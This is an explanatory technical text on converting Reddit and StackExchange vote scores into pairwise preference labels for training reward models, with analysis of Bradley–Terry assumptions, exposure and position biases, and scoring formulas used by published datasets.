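# Converting vote counts into pairwise preference labels

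## Vote scores, preference labels and the Bradley–Terry model

On Reddit and StackExchange, people post questions and answers, and readers vote the answers up or down. Since at least 2021, people who build training data for language models have converted each answer's vote total into preference labels of the form "readers preferred answer A to answer B", usually by treating the answer with the higher total as the preferred one. They use these labels to train a reward model, a program that outputs a number for how good an answer to a given question is. Developers then use that number to train a chatbot or to choose among its replies.

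High-quality human comparisons are expensive, so Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained first on millions of ready-made judgements from public websites and then on a much smaller set of purpose-made comparisons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave much the same reason in *WorldPM* for collecting about 15 million pairs.

Most projects train the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that describes a judge who looks at two things and picks one. Voters, however, were not asked to compare two answers, and a reader who upvotes one answer may never have seen the other. How badly the votes fit the model depends on choices the dataset builder makes, and a choice that helps the votes satisfy one of the model's assumptions can make them violate another.

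StackExchange and Reddit use different words for the same things. In this section, a *question* is a StackExchange question or a Reddit post, and an *answer* is a StackExchange answer or a top-level Reddit comment, meaning one that replies directly to the post.

### How voting works on the two sites

Reddit consists of topic forums known as subreddits, and anyone with an account can vote. Each user has one vote per item and may switch it from up to down or back. According to *What Is Reddit?*, a short guide to the site, 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes make a score of 8. Upvotes minus downvotes is the *net score*. Reddit also gives every new comment one automatic upvote from its own author, so Stanford, on the card that describes its SHP dataset, writes the score as one plus upvotes minus downvotes. (The guide's 12 upvotes presumably include the author's.)

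Reddit shows the total beside each comment, where later voters can see it, but doesn't show the split between upvotes and downvotes. Techwalla's *How to See the Downvotes in Reddit* explains that the split is hidden because exact counts could let spammers work out whether the site was discarding their votes. Reddit gives a rough upvote percentage for a post, and an older version of the site displayed both counts after altering them at random while keeping the total exact. Someone building a dataset therefore can't tell from the total whether a comment with a score of 8 has eight upvotes and no downvotes, or 508 upvotes and 500 downvotes.

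Votes also affect where an item appears on Reddit, because the site positions items by score. For much of the time that Mills, a researcher at Lancaster University, observed Reddit, the site's information pages explained little more than this, and users learned the rest from one another. A question's position also depends on its age. Of two posts with a score of 8, the one from 30 minutes ago ranks above the one from an hour ago, so a question keeps sinking unless its score keeps rising. When an answer arrives the next day, most of the audience has often left.

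StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on different subjects, with most of its content about programming and mathematics. Users earn the right to vote through reputation, a points total that grows when others approve of their contributions. Upvoting requires 15 points, according to the network's help page *Vote up*. Downvoting requires 125, or 100 on the site where users discuss the network itself, according to Meta Stack Exchange's list of privileges. The downvotes in a net score therefore come from a smaller and more experienced group of users than the upvotes.

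Another help page, *vote up*, explains how voting works. A user has 30 votes a day, plus ten more for questions only, and can change a vote only for a short time after casting it. An upvote on an answer earns its author ten points of reputation. The site sorts answers by number of votes unless the reader picks another order. The asker may mark one answer as *accepted*, and that answer goes to the top whatever its votes, unless the asker wrote it. Acceptance is thus the judgement of one person with a special interest in the matter. Some dataset builders add a bonus to an accepted answer's score.

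On both Reddit and StackExchange, votes raise an answer on the page, a higher place brings it more readers, and more readers bring more votes. An answer's *exposure* is the number of potential voters who saw it. Neither site corrects its scores for exposure.

### What a preference label is

A pairwise preference label records which of two answers to a question is preferred. Wang and colleagues write it as a variable Y that is 0 or 1 depending on which answer is preferred. Stanford's dataset has a field that is 1 if answer A won and 0 if answer B won, and its builders shuffled the answer order so that about half the labels are 1. Without the shuffle, a model could score well by always picking the first answer. This kind of label is a *hard label* because it records only which answer won, not how clear the win was.

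In purpose-made datasets, the label comes from someone who saw both answers. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert distinguishes ratings, where an annotator scores one answer in isolation, from rankings, where the annotator compares two answers. Lambert adds that, in practice, almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings. A forum vote is closer to a rating, though a crude one, because the voter only marks a single answer up or down. The comparison comes later, when a dataset builder records which of two answers has the higher total.

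The label reduces hundreds of votes on each side to one bit. The people who voted on A may not be the people who voted on B, and they may have voted on different days and seen different vote totals. In its card, Stanford calls the result a collective preference, in contrast to the individual preferences in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between machine-written replies.

Much of the raw data yields no preference labels, because a question needs at least two answers with different scores to form a pair. Wang and colleagues found that most StackExchange questions have only one answer, and that many answers have no upvotes.

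### What a reward model does with the label

Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model. They replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, r, after the end of the text. This number is the *quality value* of the answer as a response to the question. During training, the model computes r_A for the question with answer A and r_B for the same question with answer B, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher value.

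Once trained, the reward model can assign a quality value to a single answer, without a second one for comparison. In reinforcement learning, it supplies the reward that a chatbot learns to increase. In a simpler method, best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest quality value. Either way, any quirk the reward model learned from the vote data carries over into the product.

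The Bradley–Terry model is the link between the labels and the numbers. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, begins with the 1952 form, in which every item has a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A neural network naturally produces numbers that can be negative, so the next step is to write each strength as p = exp(r). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) then gives the form in general use:

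P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference, written σ(r_A − r_B). It equals one half when the two quality values are the same and approaches 1 as r_A − r_B increases.

To fit the model, one looks for the quality values that make the observed labels as probable as possible. That means multiplying together the probabilities of all the observed results. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns "as large as possible" into "as small as possible", which is how machine-learning software likes its problems. For one pair in which A won, what remains is the loss:

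loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

Askell and colleagues write the same quantity as log(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a quality value of 2 and B a value of 1. The difference is 1, so the model's probability that A wins is about 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the label has A as the winner, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if it has B. Training on vote data makes many millions of small corrections to such differences, each proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong result. In this example, the unexpected label, B, produces a larger correction (0.73) than the expected label, A (0.27).

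The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two quality values, so values of 12 and 11 would have given the same results as 2 and 1. Because both answers in a pair always respond to the same question, the data also don't determine how an answer to one question compares with an answer to another. A reward model will still give each answer a score, but the vote-derived labels provide no direct evidence about the difference between those scores.

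If 100 judges compare A with B and 73 choose A, the total loss is lowest when the difference is log(73/27), or about 1. With a single label, the loss has no minimum and keeps shrinking as the difference grows. A vote-derived dataset normally has exactly one label for each pair. The differences stay limited because the same weights must fit every other pair in the dataset and because training usually goes through the data only once.

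### Six assumptions

Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry model as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Vote data fit some of the six assumptions below far worse than others. Four are assumptions of the model itself, so the formula is wrong if they fail. The other two concern estimation, and if they fail, the fitted numbers can be misleading even when the formula is right.

| Name | What has to hold | Belongs to |
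|---|---|---|
| Single scale | Each answer to a question has one quality value, and the chance of winning depends on the answers only through those values | The model |
| Logistic link | The chance that A wins is the logistic function of r_A − r_B | The model |
| No ties | Every comparison has exactly one winner | The model |
| No effect of presentation | Position, order and visible votes do not change the chance that A wins | The model |
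| Independent comparisons | Given the quality values, the result of one comparison carries no information about the result of another | Estimation |
| Selection unrelated to the outcome | The chance that a pair enters the dataset does not depend on which answer won | Estimation |

Preferences on a single scale cannot be circular. If A is more likely than not to beat B, and B to beat C, then A must be more likely than not to beat C. Lambert points out that real preferences have more than one dimension, with helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste all combined into one number, and that people's choices between complicated things can be circular. On a forum, one group of voters may reward a joke and another a citation.

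The logistic link sets an exact win probability for each score difference. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score difference is about 1, so A scores about 2 higher than C and should beat C about 88% of the time. A bell-curve link would give nearly the same result, 89%. The choice of link matters most for the pairs with the most one-sided results. If both win rates are 95% instead, C's chance of beating A is roughly 0.28% under the logistic link and about 0.05% under the bell-curve link.

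Whether ties can occur depends on the data collection method. Lambert notes that the early Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, had a tie button, while the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early versions of Claude had no midpoint, so raters had to choose. Vote scores often tie because many answers have small totals. Askell and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both sample only pairs of answers with different scores, which removes ties before training.

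The formula has no term for which answer stood higher on the page. In a laboratory, one can shuffle the order so that the effect cancels out, but a forum that sorts by votes puts the answers with the most votes on top. Votes already on display also influence voters, an effect called *herding*. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes an earlier comparison by Wu and Huberman of two online platforms, one that showed voters previous ratings and one that hid them until after the vote. When users had no information about earlier ratings or page views, the opinions they expressed tended to follow regular patterns. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) warn that position and presentation sway upvotes, and that popular answers can gain more votes through a rich-get-richer effect.

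Multiplying the probabilities of the comparisons is correct only if their results are independent. Violating this assumption is the milder of the two estimation problems. If each comparison on its own still follows the formula, the fitted values still estimate the right quantities. But the dataset holds less information than its number of pairs suggests, because an answer that appears in ten pairs brings the same votes, with the same random errors, to all ten.

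Selection that depends on the outcome is worse, because more data do not correct it. In the earlier example of 100 judges, 73 chose A and 27 chose B. If a builder discards half of B's wins, A has 73 wins against 13.5, and the fitted difference rises from about 1.0 to about 1.7. Discarding half of all 100 comparisons at random would have left the expected result near 1.0. Choosing pairs by subject or by the date of the question does not cause this problem, as long as the choice does not depend on who won.

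### The datasets

Six collections of vote-derived pairs recur in the later discussion.

- Anthropic pretraining pairs (2021): 5.8 million training pairs from StackExchange and 1.1 million from Reddit, which Askell and colleagues prepared.
- SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023): 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, by Stanford's count.
- SHP-2 (2023): the successor to SHP, with more than a million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 StackExchange sites.
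- StackExchange Paired (2023): between 10 million and 100 million pairs from StackExchange, according to Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* page; lvwerra (2023), in *stack-exchange-paired*, added new data splits that March.
- Microsoft axiomatic pairs (2023): pairs from 905,000 StackExchange questions with about 3.4 answers each, which Rosset and colleagues combined with pairs built by other rules, many of them using machine-written answers.
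- WorldPM (2025): about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, the work of Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University.

The dataset sizes are not directly comparable because the Microsoft figure counts questions, which at 3.4 answers each would allow roughly four million pairs. A dataset builder can also create more pairs without collecting more votes, by matching up more of the answers to the same question.

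### A running example

One invented Reddit question will serve to test each choice. It has four answers, whose scores include Reddit's automatic vote:

| Answer | Posted after | Score |
|---|---|---|
| W | 10 minutes | 120 |
| X | 1 hour | 60 |
| Y | 3 hours | 90 |
| Z | 20 hours | 8 |

Four answers make six possible pairs. If the higher score always wins, they come out as follows:

| Pair | Winner by score | Scores | Posted first |
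|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | W | 120 and 60 | W |
| W and Y | W | 120 and 90 | W |
| W and Z | W | 120 and 8 | W |
| X and Y | Y | 60 and 90 | X |
| X and Z | X | 60 and 8 | X |
| Y and Z | Y | 90 and 8 | Y |

All six labels agree with one ranking: W, then Y, then X, then Z. This is guaranteed, because four different scores always fall into a single order. Six labels with two possible values each allow 64 patterns, but scores can produce only 24 of them, one for each way of ordering four answers. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as W beating X, X beating Y, and Y beating W. If the four answers were equally good and a separate judge decided each pair, all 64 patterns would be equally likely. The labels in the table are perfectly consistent because they all come from the same four scores, but a reward model trained on all six pairs would treat them as six separate pieces of evidence.

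## When vote counts can be read as Bradley–Terry comparisons

In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traced his interest in the method to tests of taste and smell, where no natural measuring scale exists and people judge best with only a few samples in front of them. In one of Bradley and Terry's 1952 examples, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets and chose one of two roasts in every comparison.

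Forum voters make no such choice, but under certain conditions two vote counts hold the same information as a long series of tastings.

### From two counts to a win probability

Suppose that E_A readers see answer A, and that each of them upvotes it with some small probability, whatever the others do. The number of upvotes then closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of events that have many chances to happen and a small probability each time. Its mean is the exposure times the share of readers who upvote. If that share is exp(r_A), where r_A is the quality value, then

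mean upvotes on A = m_A = E_A · exp(r_A)

and likewise m_B = E_B · exp(r_B) for answer B. (A share of 5% corresponds to r = −3, but only differences between quality values count.)

Now let A receive a upvotes and B receive b, with n = a + b. If the two counts are independent, the probability of this result is the product of two Poisson probabilities:

P(a, b) = [m_A^a · exp(−m_A) / a!] · [m_B^b · exp(−m_B) / b!]

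The total n also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean m_A + m_B. Dividing P(a, b) by the probability of that total gives the probability of the split once n is known. The exponentials cancel, and what remains is a binomial distribution:

P(a, b given n) = [n! / (a! · b!)] · s^a · (1 − s)^b, where s = m_A / (m_A + m_B)

So the n votes behave like n tosses of a coin that comes up A with probability s. Putting the exposures and quality values back in and taking the log of the odds gives

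log(s / (1 − s)) = r_A − r_B + log(E_A / E_B)

With equal exposure, the last term is zero and s = σ(r_A − r_B), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Each vote then counts as one comparison, and log(a/b) estimates the difference in quality values, or *quality gap*.

Statisticians sometimes call the step from Poisson counts to a binomial the "Poisson trick". In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace this route to the model to Audley (1960) and Stern (1990). In their version, two teams score at random moments, each at its own steady rate, and the first to score wins. A team's probability of winning is its share of the combined rate.

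In the running example, W has a score of 120 and Y has 90. If nobody downvoted either, removing the authors' automatic votes leaves W with 119 upvotes and Y with 89. The estimated gap is log(119/89), or 0.29, with a standard error of 0.14 by the usual approximation, √(1/a + 1/b). This is a modest preference, equivalent to W winning 57% of comparisons, and it isn't measured very precisely.

W's lead over Z looks far more decisive, at 119 upvotes to 7 and an estimated gap of 2.8, but exposure could explain much or all of it, because W appeared after 10 minutes and Z after 20 hours. If ten times as many people saw W, exposure accounts for log 10 (about 2.3) of the gap and quality for only about 0.5. If 17 times as many people saw it, exposure accounts for the whole gap. The scores alone aren't enough to separate exposure from quality, because each answer has only one score, which estimates the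 product of exposure and upvote share.

### Upvotes, independence and a common readership

The derivation uses upvotes, but both sites display net scores. The difference between two Poisson counts is not a Poisson count, so the binomial result no longer follows. Using net scores also changes the estimated gap. If A has 60 upvotes and 20 downvotes, and B has 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, the gap is log(60/40), or 0.41, from upvotes and log(40/20), or 0.69, from net scores. One could define quality as expected net score instead, but the precision of the estimate would still depend on the number of votes behind each score. StackExchange's public archive records the day and direction of every vote, so a dataset builder can count upvotes separately there, but only the net score is available for Reddit comments.

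Voters must also act independently. If an early upvote brings further upvotes (herding), the counts vary more than Poisson counts would, and the standard error above is too small. How much herding distorts the estimated gap depends on whether early luck evens out between answers.

The votes for A and B must also come from the same mix of readers, because preferences can vary between readers. In Bradley and Terry's pork roast experiment, two tasters each made ten comparisons involving the first diet. According to Bradley, one chose that diet once and the other chose it seven times. Pooled across both tasters, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, which looks like near-indifference even though the tasters disagreed sharply. On a forum, specialists could see one answer in the first hour and casual visitors another the next day. Even if both answers had equal exposure, the vote ratio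 would still partly reflect the difference between the two audiences.

### Measuring exposure

Separating exposure from quality requires observing the same item at more than one position on the page. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) did this for links on Reddit and on Hacker News, a site where users submit and upvote technology stories, by recording positions and votes every ten minutes from May 26 to June 6, 2014.

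A comparison from Hacker News shows how much placement can affect scores. Stoddard selected stories that entered the main ranking within 30 minutes of submission with exactly three upvotes, so their records were nearly identical. The page each story entered on depended on the ages and scores of the other stories at that moment. Stories that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

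Stoddard then fitted a Poisson model in which the expected number of votes in each ten-minute interval is

exp(position effect + quality + age effect + score effect)

The exponentiated position effect corresponds to E, and the exponentiated quality term corresponds to exp(r). The age term accounts for any decline in interest as a story gets older, and the score term accounts for voters' reactions to the displayed total.

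Neither site had a measure of true quality to check the estimates against, so Stoddard tested the method on MusicLab, a 2006 experiment in which people could download songs by unknown artists. In eight versions of the site, visitors saw songs ranked by downloads. In a ninth, the order was random and the site hid the download counts. Stoddard fitted the model to the eight ranked versions and predicted downloads in the random one. The predictions were too low by a roughly constant factor but otherwise close. A constant factor does not affect the ratio of two songs' estimates.

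On Reddit and Hacker News, the model explained between 52% and 65% of the variation in held-out votes. The votes varied more than a Poisson distribution would predict. In two of the five subreddits, r/news and r/pics, the full model produced the absurd estimate that positions 200 to 300 had more views than the top 50, so Stoddard dropped the score term there. Items with high scores appear in high positions, which makes the effects of score and position hard to separate.

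Estimated quality and final score agreed fairly well. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical, ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News. This is probably the most encouraging published result for anyone who wants to use raw scores, but part of the agreement is built in because both quantities come largely from the same votes. The study also leaves out items that sank early. Of about 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News in the period, only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and an item needed at least five usable observations to get a quality estimate. The correlation is therefore no evidence about good answers that few people saw, and Z may be one of them.

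Stoddard also studied links, and excluded discussion forums because comments can change what a discussion post is worth. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) provides evidence on answers. In August 2009, StackExchange began ordering answers with equal scores randomly instead of putting the older one first. The researchers compared votes on tied pairs on Stack Overflow, the network's largest programming site, using about 200,000 votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it.

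The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. With 15 answers on the page, it received about 45% of the pair's votes in first place and about 35% under random order. Since random order averages over both places, Burghardt and colleagues infer that the older answer gets about 25% when it comes second. Moving from second to first therefore raises its log-odds of getting the vote by about 0.9. If the effect is symmetrical, the upper place multiplies an answer's votes by about 1.6 relative to the place just below it and adds about 0.45 to the apparent quality gap, which is more than the whole gap estimated for W and Y.

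Page-view data alone probably can't correct for an answer's position, because position seems to affect votes in ways beyond how many people see the answer. The same researchers tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers chose the best of two or eight real StackExchange answers in random order, and the researchers tracked which answers they moved the mouse over. With eight answers and no scores displayed, workers moved the mouse over answers high and low in the list about equally often, but favoured those near the top. With two answers, they favoured the last. Mouse movement is an imperfect measure of reading, but if it is roughly right, E has to include the other effects of position as well as the number of people who saw an answer.

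Dataset builders rarely have position histories, and even more rarely a random reordering. Some instead use posting times to try to infer at least the sign of log(E_A/E_B).

### The other answers on the page

The derivation so far covers only two answers, A and B. Questions often have more, and the ratio of the rates m_A and m_B must not depend on which other answers are present, even if the rates themselves do.

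Under the Poisson model, when a page with several answers receives a vote, the probability that it goes to answer A is A's rate, m_A, divided by the sum of all the answers' rates. Adding another answer increases the sum and lowers each existing answer's probability, but the odds between A and B stay at m_A to m_B. Economists and psychologists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

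Luce made it the foundation of a theory of choice in 1959. His Choice Axiom concerns a person choosing one option from a set. It requires the probability of choosing A from the full set to equal the probability that the choice falls within some smaller group containing A, multiplied by the probability of choosing A when only that group is available. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, restate Luce's theorem. As long as each option has some chance against every other, the axiom holds exactly when one can give every option a number α such that

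P(A from the set) = exp(α_A) / sum of exp(α) over the set

This is the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options, and when there are more, it is the Poisson model's formula for the probability that each option gets the next vote, with α_A = r_A + log E_A.

Luce did not expect the axiom to hold for every choice. Hamilton and colleagues recount that he thought the result of a complex choice made in stages would probably depend on how people grouped the options. Reading a page of answers looks like such a choice, because people first decide how far to scroll, then which answers to read properly, and only then whether to vote.

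Suppose that 1,000 readers see both A and B, and that A gets 100 upvotes and B gets 80. The estimated gap is log(100/80), or 0.22. Then a new answer, C, takes second place and pushes B down to third, where only 300 people read it. With the same upvote share, B now gets 24 votes, and the estimated gap becomes log(100/24), or 1.43, even though neither A nor B has changed. Someone who knew that B's readership had dropped from 1,000 to 300 could subtract log(1000/300), or 1.20, and recover 0.22.

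That repair doesn't always work. Suppose instead that everyone reads all three answers, but C offers the same solution as B and readers upvote that solution only once. If half of B's votes go to C, A leads B by 100 to 40 and the apparent gap is 0.92. B's exposure didn't fall, so there is nothing to subtract. The gap would not have changed if C had taken the same fraction of votes from A as from B.

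In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) analyzed about 35 million votes from 250 StackExchange communities. They decided against a standard model of choice among several options because the number of answers affected votes in a way that seemed to contradict independence of irrelevant alternatives. The strongest predictors of a vote included an answer's place on the page and its share of the total words in all the answers to the question. That share changes whenever someone else posts an answer, even if the answer itself is unchanged. On technical sites with many answers, a model that used only page order predicted votes about as well as one with a dozen attributes.

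These data are observational, and the people who vote on a question with 15 answers may differ from those who vote on one with two. The researchers raise this possibility and call it the "lazy voter" hypothesis. The same doubt applies to a pattern in the tied pairs from Stack Overflow, where voters favoured the older answer when two or three answers were visible and the newer one when there were many.

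The Mechanical Turk experiment avoids this doubt by showing workers either two or eight answers to the same questions. After averaging over positions, Burghardt and colleagues found that the popularity of the two oldest answers in the two-answer version correlated with their popularity in the eight-answer version, at 0.58 without displayed scores and 0.74 with them. So adding answers doesn't completely change which ones people prefer. Much of the distortion seems to come from the order of the answers, which dataset builders can't randomise, although a forum could.

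### One vote or the majority

Even if every condition held, a dataset builder could still confuse two events that have different probabilities. In the derivation, "A beat B" means that one vote went to A and not to B, but in a vote-derived dataset it normally means that A finished with more votes.

Take two answers with equal exposure, and suppose A's true share of their votes is 55%. The quality gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. With 11 votes between them, A wins the majority if it gets at least six, and the binomial distribution puts the probability of that at 0.63. A reward model that correctly learned to predict this label would need a gap of log(0.63/0.37), about 0.5. More votes make the majority more certain:

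| Votes on the pair | Probability that A has the majority | Gap implied by the hard label | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 101 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 | 7 | 0.2 |

The voters' preference is the same in every row. Only the traffic differs.

Suppose a busy forum has 1,000 questions, each with one answer that includes a worked example and one that doesn't, and each pair of answers gets 1,001 votes. If 55% of readers' votes go to the worked example, and the answer with more votes gets the label, the worked example wins about 999 of the 1,000 labels. On a quiet forum with the same 55% preference but 11 votes per pair, it wins about 630. The subject and tone of a question often indicate which forum it came from, so a reward model can learn a reward gap of about 7 for the busy forum and 0.5 for the quiet one. If the model can't distinguish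 the forums and sees equal numbers of pairs from both, the best single gap is about 1.5, roughly seven times the 0.2 that a 55% preference implies.

Gaps that are all too large by the same factor matter little, because one can divide by that factor. Hamilton and colleagues describe a contest in which this happens exactly. Votes arrive one at a time, and the first answer to lead by k votes wins. The log-odds of winning are then k times the log-odds of winning a single vote. With k = 10, a gap of 0.2 becomes 2, a gap of 0.4 becomes 4, and the Bradley–Terry model still fits perfectly.

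Forum voting doesn't stop at a fixed lead, though. Winning a majority of 11 votes means being the first to reach six, and in such a race the formula changes with the number of votes needed to win. Stern showed in 1990, and Hamilton and colleagues also report, that a race to one vote gives the logistic link, while a race to a very large number approaches the bell-curve link. The two curves are so alike that the change of link is a minor problem when the number of votes is fixed. A larger problem is that the number of votes varies from a handful to thousands within the same dataset, so no single divisor restores the gaps.

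If quality alone tips the votes, a majority of 1,001 votes on the busy forum identifies the better answer far more reliably than a majority of 11. Someone who uses the reward model only to pick the best of several replies may therefore care little about inflated gaps. But in reinforcement learning the size of the reward also matters, and an exaggerated gap can push a chatbot hard towards a feature that readers barely preferred.

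But a small advantage in exposure looks just as decisive. If A and B are equally good but 22% more people see A, A's expected share of the votes is again 55%, and with 1,001 votes it again wins the label 99.9% of the time. A hard label therefore doesn't distinguish an answer that readers liked slightly more from one that slightly more readers saw. A soft label of 0.55 would show how small the lead was, but not what caused it.

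## Computing a score and choosing the smallest gap that counts

Before labeling pairs, a dataset builder has to decide how to score each answer and how far apart two scores must be for one answer to count as preferred. Two published formulas can give opposite labels to the same votes, and some gap rules discard pairs whose difference is very unlikely to be due to chance while keeping others whose order is close to random.

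### From votes to a score

Four formulas recur in the datasets:

| Where | Score of an answer |
|---|---|
| Reddit | 1 + upvotes − downvotes |
| StackExchange | upvotes − downvotes |
| Anthropic pretraining pairs, StackExchange part (2021) | log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer; −1 if "upvotes" is negative |
| WorldPM (2025) | upvotes − downvotes, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer |

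In the third formula, "upvotes" presumably means the net score, since an upvote count can't be negative. Askell and colleagues used that formula only for StackExchange. For Reddit, they labelled whichever of two comments had more upvotes as the better one, and they stated no minimum gap.

The logarithm compresses large scores. Going from 1 net vote to 3 adds one point, and so does going from 63 to 127. If two answers get equal exposure, the log of the ratio of their votes estimates the gap in their quality, so this scale is close to the one the Bradley–Terry model uses. Adding 1 inside the logarithm keeps it defined for an answer with no votes.

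Anthropic's formula and WorldPM both add 1 for acceptance, but Anthropic's bonus is much larger. Its scores are on a log₂ scale, so one extra point is equivalent to doubling the votes, however many there are. WorldPM adds only a single vote. Suppose the asker accepted an answer with 22 net votes, and another answer has 44. Anthropic's formula gives both answers 5 points before the bonus, so the accepted one wins 6 to 5. WorldPM would compare 23 with 44 and label the other answer as preferred.

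In Bradley–Terry terms, Anthropic's bonus for acceptance adds log 2, or about 0.69, to an answer's apparent quality value. WorldPM's adds the same 0.69 to an answer with one vote but only 0.01 to an answer with 100. The asker is only one person, which favors the small bonus, but the asker also had the problem and may have tried the solution, unlike most voters, which favors the large one. Both bonuses double count acceptance to some extent, because StackExchange moves an accepted answer to the top of the page, where it collects more votes. It seems wise to store acceptance in its own column and apply the bonus later.

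### What a net score hides

The choice of scoring formula determines what "preferred" means in the labels. For example, suppose one answer has 50 upvotes and 45 downvotes, and another has 5 upvotes and no downvotes. Both have a net score of 5, so a builder who uses net scores drops the pair as a tie. The first answer leads ten to one if only upvotes count, but the second leads by 100% to 53% on the share of votes that were positive.

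The two net scores of 5 also differ in reliability. If upvotes and downvotes arrive independently, as in the Poisson model, the standard error of a net score is about the square root of the total number of votes. That is √95, or about 9.7, for the first answer and √5, or about 2.2, for the second, so the true balance of opinion on the first answer could easily be negative.

A builder can recover the split between upvotes and downvotes from the StackExchange archive but not from Reddit. Old files with separate Reddit counts are a poor substitute because Reddit altered the counts it displayed, a practice known as *vote fuzzing*. Stoddard, who collected these counts in 2014, had to transform them extensively before using them. The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site's new voting system* reports that Reddit has since replaced them with a "% like it" figure, and mentions the false negativity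 that fake downvotes had created.

The upvote percentage doesn't help much either, because it describes the question and not the answers. SHP's upvote-ratio field, for example, applies to the post. Pushshift, an archive that has collected Reddit data since 2015, offers a partial substitute by storing a number with each comment that marks whether it is controversial. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) lists this number among the main fields. An answer marked controversial with a net score of 5 is probably closer to the case of 50 upvotes and 45 downvotes, and a cautious builder could leave it out.

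### Negative scores and shifted scores

The *score ratio* is the higher net score in a pair divided by the lower, and the *score difference* is the higher minus the lower. Ratios work in SHP because it includes only answers with a score of at least 2, which means their upvotes from other people outnumber their downvotes. SHP-2 keeps that minimum for Reddit. For StackExchange it accepts any nonzero score, even a negative one, on the grounds that a negative score there probably marks a mistaken answer, which a reward model can learn from, rather than a toxic one.

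A ratio of net scores is meaningless when the lower score is negative. An answer with 40 net votes against one with −1 gives a ratio of −40. An answer with −1 against one with −4 gives 0.25, although the first answer won. If a builder keeps only ratios of 2 or more, every pair with a negative lower score disappears, including 40 against −1, where voters clearly preferred the first answer. The filter therefore removes the mistaken answers that SHP-2 was designed to include. SHP-2 also defines its score-ratio field as always at least 1, which plain division can't guarantee for these pairs, so anyone who filters on the field should first check what it contains.

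Adding a constant to make every score positive doesn't solve the problem. If the builder adds 10, a pair with scores of 2 and 1 becomes 12 and 11, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.09. Anthropic's formula gives every negative answer a score of −1, which works but treats −1 and −40 as a tie. It also makes a single downvote on an answer with no votes count for a full point, as much as a doubling does elsewhere on the scale. A score difference handles negative numbers as they are. A builder who has the StackExchange archive can also use a ratio of upvotes alone, which ignores the downvotes.

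Reddit's automatic vote shifts scores slightly in the same way. If one answer has two upvotes from other people and another has one, with no downvotes, the scores on Reddit are 3 and 2 and the ratio is 1.5. The same votes on StackExchange give a ratio of 2. A single threshold for a mixed dataset such as SHP-2 is therefore stricter on Reddit for answers with few votes. The shift hardly matters at scores like W's 120 and X's 60, unless the ratio is exactly at the threshold. This pair's ratio is exactly 2, so the pair is kept if the rule is "at least 2" but dropped if it is "more than 2".

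### Altered scores and early snapshots

Sources disagree on whether Reddit displays an exact total. According to Techwalla's guide, the total is exact, but the upvote and downvote counts behind it are altered. Baumgartner and colleagues warn that Reddit fuzzes the real score of both posts and comments to hinder spam bots.

The Verge's *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016) reports that Reddit's founding engineer, Christopher Slowe, announced the removal of "outdated, unnecessary" rules that masked the scores of posts. Reddit also recalculated the scores of older posts, and many rose. The same post can therefore have a higher score in a file from after the change than in one from before it. The announcement was about posts, so it mostly matters for rules that select questions by score, such as SHP's requirement that a question have a score of at least 10.

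The alteration matters for answers if it could reverse a label. A random shift of one or two points could reverse the label for answers scored 5 and 4, but not for answers scored 44 and 22. This is a reason to require a minimum score difference on Reddit, even when relying mainly on ratios. If the alteration changes between requests, fetching each score several times and averaging the results would also reduce it.

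A larger error can come from when an archive recorded the score. *What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (2024), a study of jokes on the subreddit r/ProgrammerHumor, reports that Pushshift saves posts very soon after they appear and seldom updates their details. The study took its list of posts from Pushshift and then fetched their current scores from Reddit.

Early snapshots distort labels most when only some of a question's answers are recorded early. In the running example, Y ends with 90 and X with 60. Suppose the archive recorded Y half an hour after it appeared, with a score of 20, and X a month later. The file would show X ahead by 60 to 20, which reverses the label. Even when every answer is recorded after the same delay, a short delay leaves small, noisy scores.

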